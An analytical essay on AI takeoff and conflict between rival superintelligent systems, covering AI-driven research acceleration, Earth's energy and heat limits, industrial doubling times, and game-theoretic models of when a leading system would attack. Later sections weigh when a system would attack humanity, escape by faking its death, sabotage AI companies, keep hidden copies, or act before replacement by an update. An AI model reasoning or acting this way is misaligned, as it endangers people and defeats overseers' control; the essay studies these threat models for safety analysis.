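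The lead has also shifted between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates Epoch's scores by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which took it past its competitors. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, suspects that both companies benefited from the same advance, large-scale training of models to reason, which Anthropic reached later. If so, Anthropic caught up despite being more than a year late with an important method.

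This evidence doesn't settle how close OpenAI's and Anthropic's best systems are, because both companies have unreleased models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that in the loss data OpenAI published in November, an internal model did better than every model the company has released. METR's team saw results for unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has published a comparison of the two companies' strongest internal systems. If the leading company kept its best model for its own research, its lead could grow while public rankings still showed a tie.

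### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

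Doubling the pace of AI progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than two times. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) attributes progress to more computing power for training and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit and total progress rises from two units to four, with computing power still contributing one, better methods must contribute three. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in methods. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour must increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally say about twelve.

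Cotra notes that if this acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less convinced and breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. Davidson now considers the first step much stronger than before METR's findings, and the other two slightly stronger. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap progress at several times today's pace, but Davidson is unsure whether it will.

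Internal data from OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is further from automating research than benchmark scores imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the companies' figures on their own use of AI with extrapolations from benchmarks. The extrapolated length of task that AI could complete with an 80 per cent success rate was 33 times the length it managed in practice at OpenAI and 41 times the length it managed at Google. The forecasts in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times too high for both companies. The gap is also widening at OpenAI, where the length of task AI could handle grew much more slowly from June to October than either kind of forecast predicted.

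Faster research lengthens a developer's lead only if its rivals don't speed up too. Anthropic and OpenAI both use AI in their research, so one could stay about the same number of months ahead of the other while each month brings more progress.

OpenAI's loss data seem to show progress accelerating sharply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Broader measures of capability, including Epoch's index, don't show the same break. METR's tentative explanation for the difference is that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*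 (2026). Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers train it to reason and carry out tasks.

The break may have a more ordinary cause than runaway self-improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits Mowshowitz's reading of the data, in which GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than GPT-4's despite arriving almost three years later. On gw's account, the two big improvements came five or six months apart, about what one would expect if the largest training runs take three to four months. If so, a company that had stalled for two years would have made up the lost ground in well under a year.

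## Why rival systems would want the same resources, and how fast these could run out

Two systems of nearly equal strength have no need to fight if each can get what it needs without taking anything from the other. Whether this is possible depends on what they want, how much of it the Earth holds and how fast they use it.

Rival systems would probably compete for computing power first. A system that breaks into a data centre can run more copies of itself the same day, whereas a captured copper mine becomes useful only after months of smelting and manufacturing. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates that one server with eight AI chips could replace over a hundred workers. The estimate depends on how much computation it takes to match a human brain, and plausible figures for that differ by a factor of ten thousand.

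Rival systems would also want energy, because chips need electricity. *The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) discusses a paper by Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, who calculate that AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. At recent growth rates, it would use as much as everything else combined by about 2050.

Generating more electricity takes land for panels and power stations, and metals for cables and machinery. Nearly all of the energy ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space, so its capacity for extra heat is a resource too. That capacity is hard to share because heat crosses borders. If one system warmed the planet, its rival's data centres would become harder to cool, even if the two had carefully divided up the land. Rockets and launch sites become important once a system can build industry in space.

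### Goals that can be satisfied

A goal is satiable if a finite amount of resources can fully achieve it, and insatiable if more resources always help. Calculating as many digits of pi as possible is an insatiable goal, while keeping one city supplied with clean water seems satiable at first.

Suppose two systems each need 1,000 terawatts of power, about fifty times what humanity uses now. The Earth absorbs roughly 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, so both could have all they need and leave 98 per cent unused. But if both want to calculate as many digits of pi as they can on their own computers, each could always use the power the other takes, however much there is. Rivalry is unavoidable only in this second case, and even then the two could agree to divide the power rather than go to war.

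Goals that can be fully satisfied may be rarer than they look, because a system can always use more resources to make sure it has succeeded, as Bostrom's paperclip-maker does. But the added certainty soon becomes tiny. A system that is already 99.9 per cent certain of success can gain at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would be foolish to start a war that carried a 1 per cent risk of destroying the system.

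Systems with insatiable goals also differ in how much risk they would accept. Suppose a system holds half the Earth and values each doubling of its resources equally. Winning a war for the other half would double its resources once. If losing left it with a thousandth of the Earth, its resources would halve about nine times, so it would need a 90 per cent chance of winning before war looked worthwhile. A system that valued every terawatt equally would need only about a 50 per cent chance.

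Fear can make satiable systems compete too. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubled every month, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Another reader answered that whoever controlled the AI systems might be in an arms race, which can absorb any amount of production. A system that needs 1,000 terawatts for itself may want 2,000 if its rival has 1,500. This demand has no natural limit, but unlike the demand for digits of pi, it would disappear if the two systems found another way to feel safe.

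Nobody knows which kind of goal a future system would have. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much we could predict without knowing. Tarsney uses random goals, as Gallow did, and shows that power tends to be useful to agents that have them. This partly answers Gallow, who doubted that agents would converge on seeking power. But Tarsney also proves that an agent's options can't all be ranked by power. For instance, a chip factory and a copper mine make different things possible, so which one a system would rather seize depends on its goals.

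Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable when an agent has a real chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This condition and Bostrom's claims about unlimited acquisition both fit a single dominant system better than two evenly matched ones.

### How many doublings the Earth has room for

The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026). Dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives about 19 terawatts. NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget* puts the sunlight that the Earth absorbs at about 240 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole surface and the whole year. The surface is 510 trillion square metres, which makes about 122,000 terawatts. The number of doublings between the two is:

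log₂(122,000 ÷ 19) ≈ 12.6

Energy use would reach that ceiling in just over a year if it doubled every month, and in almost thirteen years if it doubled every year. Dark collectors could also capture some of the 29 per cent of incoming sunlight that the Earth reflects, but capturing all of it would raise the ceiling by only half a doubling.

Scarcity would arrive suddenly. If the systems' use of sunlight doubled every month, they would still be using only an eighth of it three months before it ran out. A system that looked ahead would have a reason to act while sunlight still seemed plentiful. But sharing would seem to shorten its growth only slightly, since a system that left half the Earth to its rival would reach its own limit just one doubling sooner.

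Heat would cause trouble earlier if the energy came from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre, a tiny amount next to the 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases people have added. For larger amounts their formula is:

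rise in temperature = present temperature × [(1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^¼ − 1]

The temperature is in kelvins, so today's average of 15°C is 288. The exponent is a quarter because a surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. After five doublings of energy use, waste heat alone would warm the Earth by about 0.4 degrees. After eight it would be nearly 3 degrees, after ten about 11, and at the sunlight ceiling about 54. These figures may be slightly low. When Balbi and Lingam applied the formula to the United States and western Europe in 2100, it gave 0.36 degrees, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54.

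Nachtrieb and Smith calculated when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, this would take 67 years, or between fourteen and fifteen doublings. This is misleading as a forecast, because the calculation applies the growth rate of AI's electricity use to all human energy use. DSHR's Blog also points out that people would be unable to live on the Earth long before its surface boiled. Computers might last longer, but they also need somewhere to release their heat.

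Solar power warms the planet less than nuclear or coal power, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat because they are darker than what they cover. Suppose the ground reflects 30 per cent of sunlight, while the panels reflect 10 per cent and turn a quarter of what they absorb into electricity. By Balbi and Lingam's equations, each watt of electricity then adds about 0.9 watts of heat. A nuclear or coal plant that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity adds three watts of heat for each watt of electricity. So a system that wanted to limit heat would have a reason to prefer solar power, which takes up far more land.

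### How fast industry could double

The world's energy supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. At that rate, it would double in 41 years and reach the ceiling set by sunlight in about 520 years. A conflict over scarce energy soon after a fast takeoff therefore requires industry to grow far faster than it does now.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses official American tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. The paper assumes that AI systems and robots do all the work and that nobody invents new production methods. Today people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots could run the factories, an economy could put all its output into building more factories and robots. Output would then double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to human consumption.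 Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring it closer to two years.

Doubling every year is the speed of an economy already full of robots and machine tools. Binder estimates that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. If total energy use followed the same path and then doubled every year, it would reach the sunlight ceiling after about seventeen years instead of thirteen.

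In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Binder allows for better technology and considers only the electricity supply. The calculation starts with energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days. If all the energy, including the output of the new panels, went into making more panels, their number could double in about a week.

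Binder then designs a solar power system with the shortest payback time that known physics seems to allow. Its panels are sheets of thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out over the ground and fix with steel staples. The panels last one year, because building them to last 25 years wastes energy if the whole stock doubles every few weeks. Aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres, and batteries made mostly of iron ore store some of it for the night. The payback time of the whole system is 10.4 days.

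The factories that make all this also take energy to build. Where g is the growth rate per day, Binder's equation comes to:

10.4g + 154g² = 1

The 10.4g term is the energy that goes directly into the panels, lines and batteries. The 154g² term is the energy that goes into the factories, and it rises steeply with growth because most factories in a fast-growing economy are new and haven't yet produced much. Solving the equation gives growth of about 5.4 per cent a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Binder adds the time it takes to process materials and build the plants, which raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with up to twelve days of transport between steps, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month.

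The design needs abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces at scale. One of the battery catalysts would have to last a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Even so, Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls Binder's work the only public example its writers can think of in which someone starts from assumptions about future AI and works out how quickly it could build a particular technology.

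In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for even faster growth, with industry doubling every week. They divide the expansion into three phases: AI systems direct human workers, then robots build more robots, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. Binder doubts that atom-by-atom assembly would help much with a national power grid, because even perfect machines would have to store energy and carry it long distances. If the machines could do everything locally, Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days.

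Living things reproduce much faster than any of this. The fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, so physics allows growth at that rate. But algae don't generate electricity, hold up large structures or send energy across a continent, and Epoch AI considers biological growth rates weak evidence on their own about what AI could do.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Time for 12.6 doublings |
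|---|---|---|
| World energy supply at its 2025 growth rate | 41 years | About 520 years |
| Automated economy with 2017 methods | 1 year | Almost 13 years |
| Binder's solar system, with storage and long lines | 16 days | Under 7 months |
| Weekly doubling | 7 days | 3 months |
| Fastest algae | 2 hours | About a day |

Most of these things couldn't keep doubling until they reached the ceiling. Binder's solar panels would cover all the Earth's land, including farms and cities, by the time they produced about 6,000 terawatts. Reaching that from today's energy use would take only eight or nine doublings, or between four and five months at 16 days per doubling.

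### What could slow the growth

The 16-day figure applies only to electricity, and Binder's own calculations suggest that other industries are slower. If robots did the work and factories ran almost around the clock, the whole economy could double in about seven months with today's machinery. Free energy would cut that only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. At that pace, demand would take nearly six years to use up all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

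Chips could be a tighter limit. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argued that such a complicated industry might be impossible to expand quickly at any price, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chip factories are a small part of the economy's equipment and that building more of them can make up for long waits, but admitted not having studied the question in detail. Binder later wrote that robots, vehicles and chips might well limit growth more than energy does. If so, the first resource in dispute would also stay scarce the longest, and two systems might still be fighting over data centres while most of the Earth's sunlight went unused.

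Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years on average. Most components aren't a bottleneck, but the supply of precision gears limits humanoid robots to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, so production could double almost five times before reaching the limit. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise, but new factories would have to open first, which takes time whatever the demand.

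Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment to extract over the first several doublings of the economy. This would barely affect growth, because mining is such a small part of the economy. Cheap oil, however, would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold.

The minerals for the solar power system are a bigger problem. At about 100 terawatts, it would need more iodine and caesium than today's known reserves contain, though iodine is also available from seawater and a different design could do without caesium. The figures accompanying Binder's text suggest that known copper resources would run out before panels covered a third of the land, although Binder writes that copper would become a constraint only once they covered most of it. Covering all the land would take about 5,270 million tonnes of copper, and the world's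 known resources are 1,500 million. Superintelligent systems that followed this design would have to find more copper, use less of it or fight over it well before they ran out of land.

Most large factories also take a year or two to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build one in three to six months. Six months is a serious delay in an economy that could otherwise double every few weeks, so the faster estimates depend on factories much simpler than today's.

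Permission to build is another constraint. The Energy Institute's review reports that solar power grew by about 30 per cent in 2025, while grids and storage failed to keep up and some countries ran into limits on capital or regulation. *Analysis Points to Massive Photovoltaic Deployment To Meet Decarbonization Target* (Hicks, 2023) describes a plan to increase the world's solar capacity 60-fold by the 2050s as an "unprecedented ramp-up". If capacity doubled every month, the same increase would take six months.

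Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion without stopping it, because a state or country that refused permission would fall behind one that granted it. This argument is less persuasive if the main powers have agreed to go slowly. An AI system beyond human control wouldn't ask for permission, but it would have to seize and defend land, which is harder than getting a permit.

Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Binder's work proves an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, because Binder calculates what an economy could do if its owners arranged everything for growth, and real owners, whether human or AI, might have other priorities. Rivals would have the strongest reason to put growth first, because in an economy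 that doubles every year, as Binder notes, a two-year head start means four times the production.

### Whether space makes the Earth not worth fighting over

The Sun emits about three billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs. This follows from NASA's figure for sunlight at the Earth's distance, about 1,360 watts for each square metre directly facing the Sun, added up over a sphere of that radius. In the long run, a system with an insatiable goal would therefore gain almost nothing from the Earth's own sunlight. Veld made Agent-4 and Deep-2 give up the Earth for much the same reason.

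Reaching resources beyond Earth may not take very long either. Epoch AI describes a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg combined a 1980s design for self-copying space probes with a procedure for taking planets apart. They concluded that humanity could, within decades, start a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Earth's resources might then seem too small a share of the total to be worth a war.

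All the industry is on Earth, so a system has to build its first rockets and space factories with the machines that already exist there. Its early share of those machines could decide its share of everything later. Suppose one system sends up twice as much equipment as its rival at the same time, and both fleets then double every month. When they run out of room, the first will still have twice as much as the second, and will hold two-thirds of the solar system. A rival that escaped with a thousandth as much equipment would end up with about a thousandth as much of everything. So control of Earth's factories for a few months may be important even if Earth's sunlight is trivial.

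A larger share of the factories might also let one system stop the other from reaching space. Launch sites are few and hard to hide, and a rocket is vulnerable as it climbs. If the leader could stop every rival launch, a modest advantage on Earth would become control of everything beyond it. That would be close to absolute power, the situation in which Tarsney expects a general argument about power-seeking to be most predictive. But if a small probe could escape and copy itself far away, the leader would have to search the solar system for it, and controlling Earth would be worth less.

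Damage to the Earth would only weakly deter a system that valued all resources equally. A war that destroyed half the world's industry would set the winner back by one doubling, or one month if industry doubled monthly, while victory might permanently double its share of the solar system. The chance of losing should still deter such a system. A system whose goal required only limited resources could take what it needed from space and leave the Earth alone, if it didn't expect its rival to attack it.

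Clear rules about who owns what in space would reduce the reward for getting there first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources beyond the Earth among the challenges of very rapid progress, and recommends starting work now on a legal framework for property claims. A framework would help only if the systems expected somebody to enforce it. Whoever controls the Earth's factories and launch sites is best placed to do that until industry in space can grow without supplies from the ground.

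## When a first strike beats the defence

If a system wants more of the Earth's factories and chips than its rivals will give up, it has to decide whether and when to attack those rivals. If it attacks early, the rivals are unprepared, but it is also weaker itself. Whether striking first is worthwhile (premise 3) depends mainly on how long an attack takes, how long a defence takes and how far behind the rivals are.

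### A race between an attack and a defence

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein combine these durations in what they call the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Two systems begin takeoff at different times, and takeoff lasts equally long for both. When the leader's takeoff ends, it plans and carries out an attack as fast as it can. When the rival's takeoff ends, it builds a defence as fast as it can. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack arrives after the takeoff time plus the attack time. The defence is ready after the lag plus the takeoff time plus the defence time. Takeoff time appears in both sums and cancels out, so the leader wins if:

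attack time < lag + defence time

Otherwise the defence is ready in time and both systems survive.

Suppose takeoff lasts 100 days and the rival is 30 days behind, roughly the gap in Veld's story. If an attack takes 20 days and a defence takes 5, the attack arrives on day 120, but the rival's defence isn't ready until day 135. If the attack took 40 days, it would arrive on day 140, five days too late.

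Under this rule, the rival has to make up its lag as well as build a defence. In the example, it loses even though it can build a defence four times as fast as the leader can prepare an attack. With the same five-day defence, an American system seven months ahead of a Chinese one could spend seven months preparing its attack. If two American companies were three weeks apart, the leader would have less than a month. That might be enough for an attack that needs only software, but probably not for one that requires building and testing new weapons.

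If the lag stays the same, speeding up both attack and defence helps the leader, as long as an attack takes longer than a defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51. The lag and the defence add up to 101, so the leader wins by one unit of time. If scarce resources made attack and defence take 50 per cent longer, the attack would take 150 and the lag and defence only 126, so the leader would no longer win. But if both systems worked ten times as fast, a lag of just over 5 would be enough for the leader to win. Very rapid weapons development (premise 5) would therefore make a first strike more attractive, and limiting the systems' computing power might make one less attractive.

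### How likely the leader is to win

Nobody knows any of these durations, but guessing which is longest still helps. The three durations can come in six orders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign example probabilities to these orders from the viewpoint of somebody who expects a lag of months, attack and defence times of days, and a defence that takes about half as long as an attack.

| Order, longest first | Does the leader win? | Example probability |
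|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | Yes | 0.70 |
| Lag, defence, attack | Yes | 0.20 |
| Defence, attack, lag | Yes | 0.01 |
| Defence, lag, attack | Yes | 0.01 |
| Attack, lag, defence | Perhaps | 0.04 |
| Attack, defence, lag | Perhaps | 0.04 |

The leader is certain to win whenever the lag or the defence time alone is longer than the attack time. The four orderings of the three times in which this happens have a combined probability of 0.92, so the chance of a single winner is at least that high. When the attack time is the longest of the three, the leader wins only if the lag and the defence time together are longer. A ten-day attack succeeds if the lag is six days and the defence takes five, but not if the lag is four days and the defence takes three.

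The 0.92 figure is illustrative and depends almost entirely on the assumption that the lag lasts much longer than the attack. That assumption may be reasonable for the United States and China, but it is much less reasonable for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose public models are at most a few weeks apart.

The other method gives each duration an average and a standard deviation, which measures how much the duration typically differs from the average. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume normal distributions (bell curves) and work out two cases. Durations are in days, with standard deviations in brackets.

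| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | About 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.003 |

In the case with the 15-day lag, the leader's attack arrives 12 days late on average. The standard deviation of that margin is the square root of 3² + 3² + 1², or about 4.4 days, so the margin would have to be almost three standard deviations better than average for the attack to arrive in time. But nobody could know the lag and the attack time to within three days. If their standard deviations were ten days each, the same averages would give the leader about a 20 per cent chance of attacking in time. Whether a system accepted those odds might depend on how cautious or desperate it was.

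### When an attack is worth the risk

In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh what it would gain by winning against what it would lose by failing. Their condition amounts to a minimum chance of success:

minimum chance = (value of peace − value of failure) ÷ (value of victory − value of failure)

Suppose the leader values victory at 100 and peace at 50. If a failed attack would leave it with 40, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is better than about 17 per cent. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, the chance must be better than 50 per cent. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace would, any chance of winning is enough.

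A leader whose goal is already nearly satisfied would need much better odds of winning before it attacked, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving systems goals with an upper limit, or goals that put little weight on the distant future. They also suggest giving systems more to lose from a failed attack. A system that trades with its rivals would lose that trade, and the rivals might retaliate. Retaliation is a weaker threat to a system that has hidden copies of itself.

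The rival should nearly always defend itself, because being destroyed would be a far greater loss than the resources a defence requires. It could also attack, but the attack succeeds only if the attack time plus the rival's lag behind the leader is shorter than the leader's defence time. With a 30-day lag and a 20-day attack, the rival succeeds only if the leader takes more than 50 days to defend itself. The leader might also strike while the rival is still preparing.

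Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack even when it could choose to defend, because they think a failed attack would leave it about as well off as a successful defence. This is one of the weaker steps in the argument, because a failed attack shows the rival and other systems what the leader intends, and gives the rival good reason to prepare an attack of its own.

Nuclear deterrence works by making failure terrible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

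smallest prize = (up-front cost + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

If the up-front cost is 10 and retaliation after a failed strike would do 1,000 worth of damage, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile for a prize of about 122. At 50 per cent the prize has to be 1,020, and at 10 per cent, 9,100. Missiles hidden in submarines keep the chance of success low, so no realistic prize is big enough. The paper argues that this restraint is missing from a race to human-level AI, because whoever gets there first would be so dominant that the loser could never strike back.

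That conclusion is doubtful while governments still control nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, both have them, so bombing either one's data centres would be extremely dangerous. Cyberattacks would be less provocative, but it is unclear whether they could eliminate a rival's AI programme. A rogue system with copies in a dozen countries would be less threatened by a nuclear war than a government would, although it too would lose power stations and chip factories.

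### Not knowing who leads, or who else is there

A leader that doesn't know it is ahead has less reason to attack. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a system is certain that it and its rival are six months apart but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Suppose an attack takes two months and a defence takes one. If the system is ahead, it has seven months to complete its attack and wins easily. If it is behind, its rival finished a defence five months before the system could begin attacking. Compared with a system that knows it is ahead, it has only a 50 per cent chance of a successful attack and is more likely to be attacked itself, and both differences make defence more attractive.

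However, the system can learn something from not having been attacked. If a hostile rival were six months ahead and needed two months to attack, it would have struck four months before the system finished its takeoff. If nothing has happened by then, the system is probably ahead, or its rival is unable or unwilling to attack. The system stays uncertain longest when the lag between the two takeoffs is short.

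Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend keeping AI systems uncertain about each other's capabilities. Political scientists usually advise the opposite, because better information is supposed to prevent wars by helping the two sides agree on a bargain. Their model doesn't allow bargains, so information only helps the attacker. At the end of 2026 there is plenty of uncertainty anyway, because the leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

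Having more rivals also favours defence. A leader that wants to be the only survivor has to beat every rival and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance against each, it would have a 59 per cent chance of beating five and a 35 per cent chance of beating ten. Each extra rival might also strike first. An extra rival adds much less to the defender's work than to the attacker's, given the model's assumption that a finished defence works against everybody.

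But the results might not be independent. If all ten rivals ran on the same chips and operating system, one undiscovered flaw could give the attacker access to all of them, and having ten rivals would be hardly safer than having one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have different weaknesses, but they admit that more variety could make it harder to align all the systems with the same method.

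An attacker also can't be sure that it has counted all its rivals. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examines this problem through the "dark forest" argument, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, that a civilisation should immediately destroy any other it detects. Dam found that ten of sixteen treatments of this decision assumed a known set of players.

In Dam's worked example, an agent has found an enemy that is certain to attack it. Over three time steps, the agent can expect to be present for 2.63 steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking looks better. An unseen party could reverse this by destroying agents that strike and protecting those that don't. If the agent thinks there is more than a 44.5 per cent chance that an unseen party will act, not striking is better under some beliefs about what that party would do. The threshold falls as the agent looks further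 ahead, reaching 3.9 per cent over two hundred further steps.

Dam's result means that nobody can justify a first strike from facts about the known enemy alone, unless every alternative is certain to be fatal. It doesn't make striking a mistake, because an unseen party might just as well reward the striker as punish it. Secret AI projects, and governments that might defend a company's system, are obvious candidates for that party. The result is a problem for A. Nobody's silent war, in which the attacker is supposed to be sure of victory.

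### What the model assumes

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions and relax four of them: that the leader always attacks and the rival always defends, that both do so automatically, that each knows who is ahead, and that there are only two systems. The other four remain in all their versions:

- An attack always works against a system without a finished defence, and never works against one with it.
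- There is only one round.
- Each system chooses without seeing what the other has chosen.
- Nobody bargains.

The model's result depends most on its assumption about attacks. It defines an attack as something that permanently disempowers an undefended target, so an attack that destroys half a rival's data centres doesn't count. A real attacker would have to find every backup, and even A. Nobody conceded that some copies would probably survive. The survivors could then retaliate, which would begin a second round. The model treats defence as equally absolute, but in reality the leader could attack again a month later with a better weapon.

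A more realistic version would make victory a matter of probability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a formula that economists use for conflicts:

leader's chance = L^m ÷ (L^m + R^m)

L and R are the resources that the leader and the rival put into the fight, and m measures how much an advantage counts. If capability doubles every 3.5 months, a leader that is one month ahead is 1.22 times as capable as its rival. If capability is used to measure resources, the leader's chance of winning is 55 per cent when m is 1 and 73 per cent when m is 5. If capability doubles every week, a leader with the same lead is 20 times as capable, and its chance is 95 per cent even when m is 1. The speed of takeoff therefore matters again, as Bostrom thought it did. Nobody has a good estimate of m for a fight between AI systems.

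The assumption about choosing in secret would fail if the rival could see an attack coming. The rival could then rush out an incomplete defence, threaten to retaliate or warn others, and the leader would have to consider those responses before deciding. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein exclude bargaining because of the commitment problem, but they accept that a leader with a lot to gain from trade might keep an agreement.

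### The waiting game

The Lag-Attack-Defense model has a fixed set of systems, and the leader attacks as soon as it can. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum has proposed a different model, in which new systems keep appearing and each one has to decide how long to wait. A system must first take the world from humanity and then defeat all the other AI systems, whose goals are incompatible with its own. Its overall chance is:

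overall success = chance of takeover ÷ effective number of rivals

The number includes the system itself, so it starts at 1. It is an "effective" number because newcomers may count for more or less than one full rival. Early systems have a head start, while later ones have fewer bugs and can use newer research.

Waiting improves a system's chance of takeover but also lets more rivals appear, so the best time to attack depends on which grows faster. In both cases below, the system starts with a 1 per cent chance of takeover.

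| Years of waiting | Takeover chance doubles yearly, rivals grow 1.5 times | Takeover chance grows 1.5 times yearly, rivals double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| 6.6 | 6.8% | 0.15% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 0.06% |

If the takeover chance grows faster than the number of rivals, the system should wait about six and a half years. By then its takeover chance has reached 100 per cent, but it is one of about fifteen contenders, so its overall chance is about 7 per cent. Further delay only adds rivals. If the number of rivals grows faster, the system's chances are best on the first day, so it should attack at once, although it will fail 99 times out of 100. Even a system with one chance in a million should attack immediately if its prospects are getting worse.

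The model therefore predicts that the weakest systems will attack first. If most systems are in this position, people should see a stream of failed attacks, the opposite of the silent war that A. Nobody describes. A program might beg to be let out, for example, or fake its own death and flee to the internet. People would probably tighten security after each attempt.

Software updates add to the pressure to strike first. If a company is about to replace a system with a version that has different goals, the new version is also a rival, and the old one has until the release date to act. Companies replace their models every few months, so many systems could face such a deadline.

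A system in a hurry also has reason to choose a faster but riskier plan. If rivals grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, a plan with a 50 per cent chance of takeover after three years gives an overall chance of about 15 per cent, twice that of a plan with a 100 per cent chance after six and a half years.

The system could also slow its rivals down, for example by sabotaging AI companies or by provoking a rival into a limited attack that frightens governments. Suppose the number of rivals doubles every year, and after three years the system gives up half its chance of takeover to cut their growth to 20 per cent a year. Its overall chance eventually reaches 2 per cent, twice what it would have had on the first day. If the slowdown takes six years to arrange, there are too many rivals by then, and attacking at once is better even if the slowdown wouldn't reduce the system's chance of takeover.

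The writer also considers what happens if defeating humanity would give the winner enough power to destroy the other AI systems. The others would then have a reason to stop whichever system came closest to winning, even if that meant helping humans. Once they had stopped it, the next leader would become the target. Humans might survive for some time as useful allies of every system except the leader. But the other systems would have to notice the leader's attack early enough, and the writer doubts that alliances would last among systems that all plan to kill each other.

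Security tests in the summer of 2026 produced the nearest thing so far to early failed attacks. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, written for the news site The Record, Martin (2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. This only weakly supports the prediction, because the tests measured hacking ability and the models weren't trying to gain power.

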